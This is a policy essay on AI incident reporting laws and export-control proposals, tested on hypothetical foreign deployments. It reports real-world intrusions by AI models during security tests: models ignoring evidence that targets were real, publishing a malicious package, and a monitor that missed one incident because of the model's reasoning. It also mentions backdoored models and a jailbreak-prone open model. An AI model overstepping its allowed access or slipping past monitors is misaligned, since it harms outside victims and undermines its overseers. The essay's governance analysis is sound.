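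The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by stolen or tampered model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A patient's death caused by a hospital model's bad advice would probably not qualify unless the developer had lost control of the model.

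New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses almost the same definition. Under the text from the New York State Senate (2026), developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Its 24-hour rule is the same as California's. California can fine large developers that fail to report up to $1 million. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on such models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

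Neither law makes clear whether a developer must report an incident at a foreign site run by another company. California's covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's models and does not limit where the incident happens. American courts often presume that a state law does not apply to events elsewhere, but most large developers are based in California, where they would write and file the report. California's law is probably better read as covering a foreign incident once the developer knows about it, but it does not require a foreign operator to tell the developer anything.

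New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Most commercial models would meet this test, so an incident abroad involving one of them could be reportable. A special version built elsewhere and supplied only to a foreign ministry might not be covered.

When New York's governor signed the original act, her memo described a provision for incidents involving a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. It would let the developer explain in its report the limits of what it knew, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This suggests that the negotiators expected developers to report some incidents on systems they did not run. The amended act does not contain that provision.

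Even if the developer files a report, the importing state might not hear about it. California exempts the reports from its public records law and lets officials share them with the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York allows but does not require its office to share them with "other governmental entities", which could be read to include foreign ones.

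No federal law fills the gap. Federal and state rules on investor disclosure and data breaches cover some AI incidents, but a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In October 2026 a White House task force declared that AI companies must disclose incidents and fix any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement.

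A few days later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The practices also cover near misses. This definition is much broader than California's, but it would also need to cover customers' systems to be of much use for exports.

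### The 2026 Anthropic intrusions

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. The tests also ran without the protections Anthropic normally adds to stop customers from using its models for hacking.

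In one incident, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In another, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A third model stopped when it identified its target as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of an older model.

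Anthropic first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by dismissing evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence.

Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July 2026 and notified the affected organisations three days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But the earliest of the three dated from April, and the fourth, which happened in January, was not discovered until August. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. A reporting deadline that starts with discovery would not have shortened the delays between the incidents and their discovery.

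None of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A state official told a hearing in August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reports. In September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting, among other measures. Their recommendations were due on 16 November, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

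### The same intrusion in an exported deployment

Suppose a Portuguese government agency buys one of these models to test its own networks. A similar mistake leaves the test machines connected to the internet. The model breaks into a Spanish company's systems and copies its customer records, but nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Who would have to report? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Probably nobody, because testing one's own networks is not on the Act's high-risk list |
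| EU Code of Practice | The model's developer, to the AI Office, within five days of learning that its model caused a serious breach |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of any product whose security flaw the model exploited |
| EU data protection law | The Spanish company, usually to its national regulator within 72 hours of noticing the breach |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody, because the harm falls far below their thresholds |
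| White House directive | Possibly the American developer, but the task force has not set out clearly whether foreign customers' systems count |

The Portuguese agency made the mistake and has the best evidence, but none of these rules clearly requires it to report the attack. Data protection law might give it some duties if it found personal data from the Spanish company in its own files. Otherwise, the authorities would depend on the developer or the victim discovering the attack.

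A developer that hosts the model has a reasonable chance of doing so. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and later scanned roughly 481 million records for similar cases. Anthropic would need contractual permission to search a foreign agency's records in the same way.

If the weights are on the agency's own machines, the developer has no records to search. Someone at the agency would have to search the agency's records, and an automated monitor might not be enough. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the incident with the malicious package, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. The agency might also not think to look, since it would believe, as Anthropic did, that its test machines were disconnected.

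A foreign government body can report such an incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But studying dangerous model behaviour is the institute's job. An ordinary ministry would have fewer people able to recognise the problem and more reason to avoid the embarrassment of reporting it.

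### What a small importing state can do

A small country without such laws will still get some of the benefits of EU law. Vendors usually maintain one main version of their software, so a patch written to satisfy the EU will often reach customers in Ghana or Paraguay too. Incident reports will not reach these countries in the same way, because the developer sends them to the AI Office, which has no general duty to warn countries outside the EU.

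The country could therefore require its vendors to send it a copy of every incident report they file about the same model in Brussels, California or New York. This would add very little work for vendors, since they have already written the reports. A small ministry could also check this requirement more easily than a long list of technical standards.

The government can attach conditions to the land, power and permits that a large private data centre needs. It could require the operator to keep logs for six months, report a serious incident within 72 hours and name someone with the authority to shut the system down. These conditions would bind the operator whichever country supplied the chips or the model, and they would cover open-weight models that have no vendor.

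The country could also rely partly on European checks, as many small medicines regulators rely on reviews by larger ones. From December 2027, for example, it could admit a high-risk system only if the vendor had completed the EU assessment. It would still need local tests, because a triage system that works well in Portuguese may make dangerous mistakes in Amharic. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of a laboratory to run these tests.

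To help victims get compensation, the country could require the vendor to have an insured local subsidiary. Otherwise victims may have to sue in the vendor's home courts, which can refuse the case. American courts sent the main Bhopal lawsuits back to India in the 1980s because they judged India the more suitable place to hear them.

Vendors might respond to heavy duties by staying out of the market. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, a market of about 450 million people, and blamed uncertainty over European rules. A country of five million has far less bargaining power. It would probably do best to copy duties that vendors already meet in Europe, because vendors would struggle to argue that those duties were impossible to meet.

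These measures would do little to protect people from their own government. If the ministry that issues the permits also runs the surveillance system, it is unlikely to report itself or shut the system down. The country's citizens could not rely on the exporter's home law either, because neither California nor New York treats unlawful surveillance as a critical safety incident.

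## Proposals tested on one deployment

An American vendor owes detailed duties when it sells AI in Europe but very few when it sells the same system in most other places. Consultants, think tanks and researchers have suggested attaching duties to the export itself, so that they apply wherever the system goes. Four of these proposals are specific enough to test on an example.

### Who would do the checking

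Alvarez & Marsal's *American AI Exports Program* (2026), written to advise the Commerce Department, proposes that an independent American company verify the security of each package, monitor it continuously and escalate any violation. Vendors would keep checking their customers' affiliations, and software would block prohibited topics. Buyers and vendors that passed would get faster licensing. The consulting firm sells this kind of verification, so it would profit if Commerce adopted the plan. The paper's summary doesn't say who would receive the reports, though BIS is the obvious recipient.

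IFP, which prefers American-run cloud services in countries that are not close allies, also lists conditions for packages that give foreign countries direct access to large numbers of chips. The consortium would have to keep records, plan for incidents, let BIS inspect the site, and promptly tell BIS about any change of ownership or breach. Small sales would face almost no conditions.

Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, takes the buyer's perspective in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes argues that restrictions on open-weight models drive users to places that nobody can monitor, and proposes putting tamper-resistant modules in AI chips instead. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models would run only on registered machines, and chips that did not check in periodically would lose some of their abilities. Manufacturers that included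 the modules would face lighter export restrictions. Regional authorities set up under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would handle verification, so that buyers did not have to rely on American inspectors.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would check how countries regulate the largest training runs. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the countries that make advanced chips would not export large quantities of them to any country that failed the check. A registry would track each chip from factory to destruction. If someone diverted a chip, the last registered holder would be responsible.

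Some other proposals mainly protect the exporter. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, for example, calls for new security guarantees and new protections for American business.

### The package

Suppose a state-owned telecoms company outside the EU buys 20,000 NVIDIA B200 chips for a data centre in its country's capital, under a US licence with conditions like Qatar's. The country has no AI law.

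An American cloud company supplies the software that manages accounts and divides the chips among customers. The company can see how much computing each customer uses and can suspend accounts, but it cannot read customers' files. Customers can send requests to a closed model that an American developer hosts on its own servers. They can also use an open-weight model that the state company has downloaded, fine-tuned on government records and installed on its own chips. Another American company provides support for that model.

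The site is large by the standards of the US rental rule:

20,000 × 36,000 = 720,000,000 TPP

That is 60 times the rental threshold. At 40% of top speed, the cluster could also perform 10^26 operations in about 64 days, enough to train a very large model. Gomes and Belfield both concentrate on such training runs, so the site would interest their inspectors. But its customers could do a lot of harm by using finished models, without training any themselves.

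### The interior ministry tracks its critics

The interior ministry runs the whole country's phone records through the open-weight model to find out who is in contact with protest organisers.

The state company's engineers would probably know first, because they would help load the data. The cloud company would see only that an approved customer was using more computing power, which is roughly what Microsoft's bills showed about Unit 8200. If the ministry had used the hosted model, the developer could have read its requests, so the ministry would have good reason to avoid that model.

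The state company could close the account, but the company belongs to the same government. The cloud company could suspend the account if its terms forbade mass surveillance and someone tipped it off. The ministry might then run the model on the same chips with different software. Current US rules do not require anyone to report the surveillance. The people in the phone records would have to sue their own government.

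IFP's conditions would require the consortium to certify that nobody would use the package for military, surveillance or other uses "contrary to American national security interests". If the government were friendly to the United States and its critics posed no threat to Americans, the consortium could argue that the certification did not cover the surveillance.

Alvarez & Marsal's verifier would have a better chance of noticing, provided that it could monitor the open-weight model and that surveillance was on the list of prohibited topics. It would also have to read a lot of innocent people's messages. Suppose customers make 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of which belong to the surveillance programme. A monitor that catches 90% of those, and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, would produce this many alerts:

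900 + 9,999 ≈ 10,900 a day

About 92% of the flagged requests would be harmless. An American contractor would read thousands of private questions every day, including some from patients and civil servants, and US investigators could demand its records. Monitoring on this scale would itself be surveillance, and the buyer's objection would be hard to dismiss.

IFP and CNAS both answer the privacy objection with confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it, so the cloud company cannot read it. At least two American cloud companies offered this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa by April 2026, though CNAS warns that the extra cost is too high for some buyers. Confidential computing answers the fear of American spying well, but it would make the ministry's misuse harder to detect, because the cloud company would again have little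 evidence except bills.

Gomes's proposal is more promising for this case. Inspectors would normally see only general facts about the computing, but a credible outside complaint could trigger a closer inspection. An engineer or a journalist could then start an investigation without a contractor reading everybody's requests. Civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body and access to its logs. The weak point is the regional authority, because neighbouring governments may be reluctant to act against each other. ASEAN's members, for instance, have a long-standing policy of not interfering in each other's internal affairs.

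Belfield's agency would contribute very little here. It checks whether a country properly regulates large training runs, and the ministry has not trained anything.

### A tenant gets a new owner

A local logistics company rents 1,000 chips, three times the threshold for the US rental rule. Six months later, a Chinese group buys the firm through a holding company in a third country.

The state company now needs a US licence to keep serving this customer. It should be the first to learn of the takeover, but only if it checks ownership again after the contract starts. The chip seller faces much less legal risk. Morrison Foerster explains that each party's duty depends on what it knew at the time of its own transaction, so a seller that checked honestly should not be held responsible for a later takeover.

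The state company or the cloud company could close the account within minutes. The rental rule requires a licence but not a report, so a state company that discovered the new owner and closed the account might never have to tell BIS, unless its chip licence required it to. If it kept the account open without a licence, it could lose access to new American chips.

The rental rule would not apply to a buyer that, like NSO, is on the US Entity List but has its headquarters in a country without a US arms embargo. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms, but it soon suspended that rule. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed firm's subsidiary is not automatically subject to the same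 restrictions as its owner. Even if the rule returns, it covers exports and transfers of goods, and BIS has traditionally not treated renting computing power as either.

The proposals would do much more about the takeover than about the surveillance. Alvarez & Marsal's continuous screening could find it within weeks, and IFP would have the consortium notify BIS promptly. Both the vendor and the exporting state want to know who owns the tenant, and they can usually find out from company records without anyone reading a customer's files.

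Belfield's registry would not reveal a problem, because all 20,000 chips are still in the state company's building, though it would at least make clear that the company was responsible for them. Belfield also suggests that cloud companies report very large computing jobs to governments, but a job using 1,000 chips might well be too small to qualify.

### An agent breaks into a foreign hospital

A software company in the capital uses an AI agent, built on the hosted closed model, to test a client's network. Someone enters the wrong address. The agent breaks into the network of a hospital in a neighbouring country and disables its booking system, and the hospital has to postpone operations for two days.

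The hospital would notice the failure first, without knowing the cause. The model's developer would have the agent's requests on its servers and could probably find the relevant ones quickly if someone gave it the time of the attack. But the developer would have no particular reason to look, and the hospital would not know whom to ask. If the agent had run on the open-weight model, the only useful records might be in the state company's data centre.

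Once the developer understood what had happened, it could stop the agent by suspending the account. Under current US rules, nobody has a clear duty to tell the hospital. California's law would probably matter only if the developer had lost control of the model and a patient was injured or died. The hospital has no contract with any of these companies. It could sue the software company in a foreign court, but a small company might be unable to pay, and the state company might claim immunity.

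The proposals leave most of this unchanged. IFP would require an incident reporting plan, and Alvarez & Marsal would require escalation, but neither would require anyone to warn the victim. Both proposals were written for the Commerce Department, which may be why their reports go to Washington. Gomes wants people and companies to be liable for foreseeable harm, and logs that nobody can secretly alter would help the hospital prove its case. None of the four proposals requires anyone to carry insurance, so the hospital could win its lawsuit and still not collect damages.

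The importing state would also need staff who could answer an urgent call from the neighbouring government, read the data centre's logs and decide what to shut down. Many small states do not have such staff. According to IFP, only 33 countries hosted any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025, so most governments had never had a large commercial AI site to supervise.

Gomes proposes that small countries pool their experts in a consortium, much as regional registries already manage internet addresses for many countries. Development banks could pay for the first projects in hospitals, schools and farm advice services. Belfield would reduce the work by inspecting only the largest sites. Sharing experts seems quite realistic, since ten countries that could each afford two specialists would have a team of twenty. Sharing legal authority is harder, because the team could analyse the logs but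 only the national government could order the state company to hand them over.

### The operator refuses an update

The support company discovers that the open-weight model will write working attack code for anyone who phrases the request in a certain way. It sends the state company new weights as an urgent update. The state company refuses to install them because it would have to repeat six weeks of fine-tuning. A minister also suspects that the new model would serve American interests.

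The support company knows about the fault and the refusal, but only the state company or its government can install the weights. Current US rules do not require the support company to report the refusal. It could end its support in protest, but the fault would remain, and the harm would fall on whoever the model's users attacked.

If the fault had been in the hosted model, the developer could have fixed it without asking. If Americans ran the data centres, as IFP prefers, this control would extend to the cloud software. That would not solve the problem of a model the customer had fine-tuned, unless the operator had banned customers from running their own models, which many buyers would find unacceptable. According to CNAS, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defines AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms.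 Taken literally, that definition rules out any duty to accept a foreign update.

CNAS replies that sovereignty should mean the ability to keep services running in a crisis. When Iranian strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE in 2026, the country's rules on keeping data at home limited the use of backups abroad, and banks and payment services suffered severe outages. Refusing an update has a similar effect, because it protects the state company from American interference but leaves a dangerous fault in place. The choice still belongs to the importing state, which should understand these consequences before deciding.

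IFP's proposed "sovereign evaluations toolkit" would be useful here, although IFP offers it mainly as a way to build trust in American products. Export packages would include the toolkit so that the importing state could test for itself whether a model helps with weapons, resists attempts to bypass its protections, and complies with local law. With confidential computing, officials could test a closed model without seeing its weights. The minister would then have some evidence about the new model. This would reduce the suspicion but not remove it, because the toolkit would probably not find deliberately hidden behaviour of the kind that *Sleeper Agents* demonstrated.

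Gomes's chips could put more direct pressure on the state company because they would need a permit that an authority periodically renews. The system could work even at a site with no internet connection. The authority could make renewal depend on installing urgent fixes, though Gomes does not include this in the three starting rules. Like a vendor's permits for encrypted weights, these permits would create a remote off-switch, which Gomes accepts might deter even allied buyers. The proposed protection is to require several signatures. For example, if the importing state, the regional authority, the exporting state and the vendor each held a key, and any three could act, neither the United States nor the importing state could decide alone. However, reaching agreement would take time, which could delay urgent updates.

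| Event | Who would know first | Who could stop it | Who must report | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, present US rules | The state company's engineers | The state company; perhaps the cloud company | Nobody | Nobody, unless local courts act |
| Surveillance, with the proposals | The same engineers, or a verifier that can see requests | The same companies; a US operator, if it runs the site | The verifier or the consortium, if the use counts as a violation | Little change |
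| Barred owner, present US rules | The state company, if it checks again | The state company or the cloud company | Nobody clearly, but the state company may need a licence | The state company, through lost access to chips |
| Barred owner, with the proposals | A verifier that keeps screening customers | The same companies | The consortium, to BIS | The state company, as registered holder of the chips |
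| Hospital break-in, present US rules | The hospital, without knowing the cause | The model's developer | Nobody clearly, unless someone is seriously hurt | The hospital, unless it wins a lawsuit |
| Hospital break-in, with the proposals | The hospital, or a verifier that spots the agent | The model's developer | The verifier or the consortium, but not to the hospital | The hospital, with better evidence for a lawsuit |
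| Refused update, present US rules | The support company and the state company | The state company or its government | Nobody | Whoever is attacked |
| Refused update, with the proposals | The same companies | Perhaps an authority that controls the chips' permits | Nobody clearly | Perhaps the state company, because it modified the model |

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

China would have difficulty supplying a cluster of this size, although vendors often warn that buyers who dislike American conditions will turn to it. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well below its own needs, while American companies made about 11 million. An order for 20,000 chips would have taken between 2.5% and 10% of China's output that year, and Chinese chips are also less powerful. Huawei's bid in Egypt offered about 2,000 chips, and Egypt then announced a larger project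 with NVIDIA's technology. The United States could therefore probably ask for more than it does now without losing many buyers of large clusters.

Models are much easier to replace. The day after the US order against Anthropic in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any company can download and run. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, according to Lawfare, an American site on national security law. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three as responses to American policy. Z.ai must have nearly finished its model before the order, so the order can have affected little more than timing and marketing. Still, the marketing suggests suppliers think buyers are worried about being cut off.

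These examples show a reaction to a sudden order that nobody could have planned for. None shows a buyer leaving because of a safety condition. Just Security describes India as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because the United States has moved away from a rules-based export system. Unpublished rules add to the problem. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration had not released its new framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A buyer might well prefer strict conditions that it can read before signing to lighter ones that could change without warning.

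China, the less demanding supplier, is also becoming stricter. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover models containing restricted technology when someone deploys them on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use them over the internet. A few days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to review its most advanced models before release and to keep the most sensitive ones at home. These controls are meant to protect China's technology and security, and they would not protect the people in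 the interior ministry's phone records. But they could make it harder for a foreign government to install the best Chinese models.

A buyer that does switch may find it hard to switch again. Lawfare compares open-weight models to the subsidised Chinese equipment in Ethiopia's telecoms network, where the government needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. American vendors also hope that buyers will find their products hard to replace. IFP recommends cloud services partly because they tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure", an aim that might lead foreign governments to look for alternatives.

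The risk of losing buyers also depends on which condition is attached to the sale. A health ministry has little reason to reject quick warnings about dangerous faults and might pay extra for them. An interior ministry that wants to track protesters has a strong reason to reject monitoring for misuse. Losing that sale would prevent some harm if the ministry could not get an equally good system elsewhere. It might be unable to replace 20,000 advanced chips, but it could replace an open-weight model that sorts phone records on a few hundred chips.
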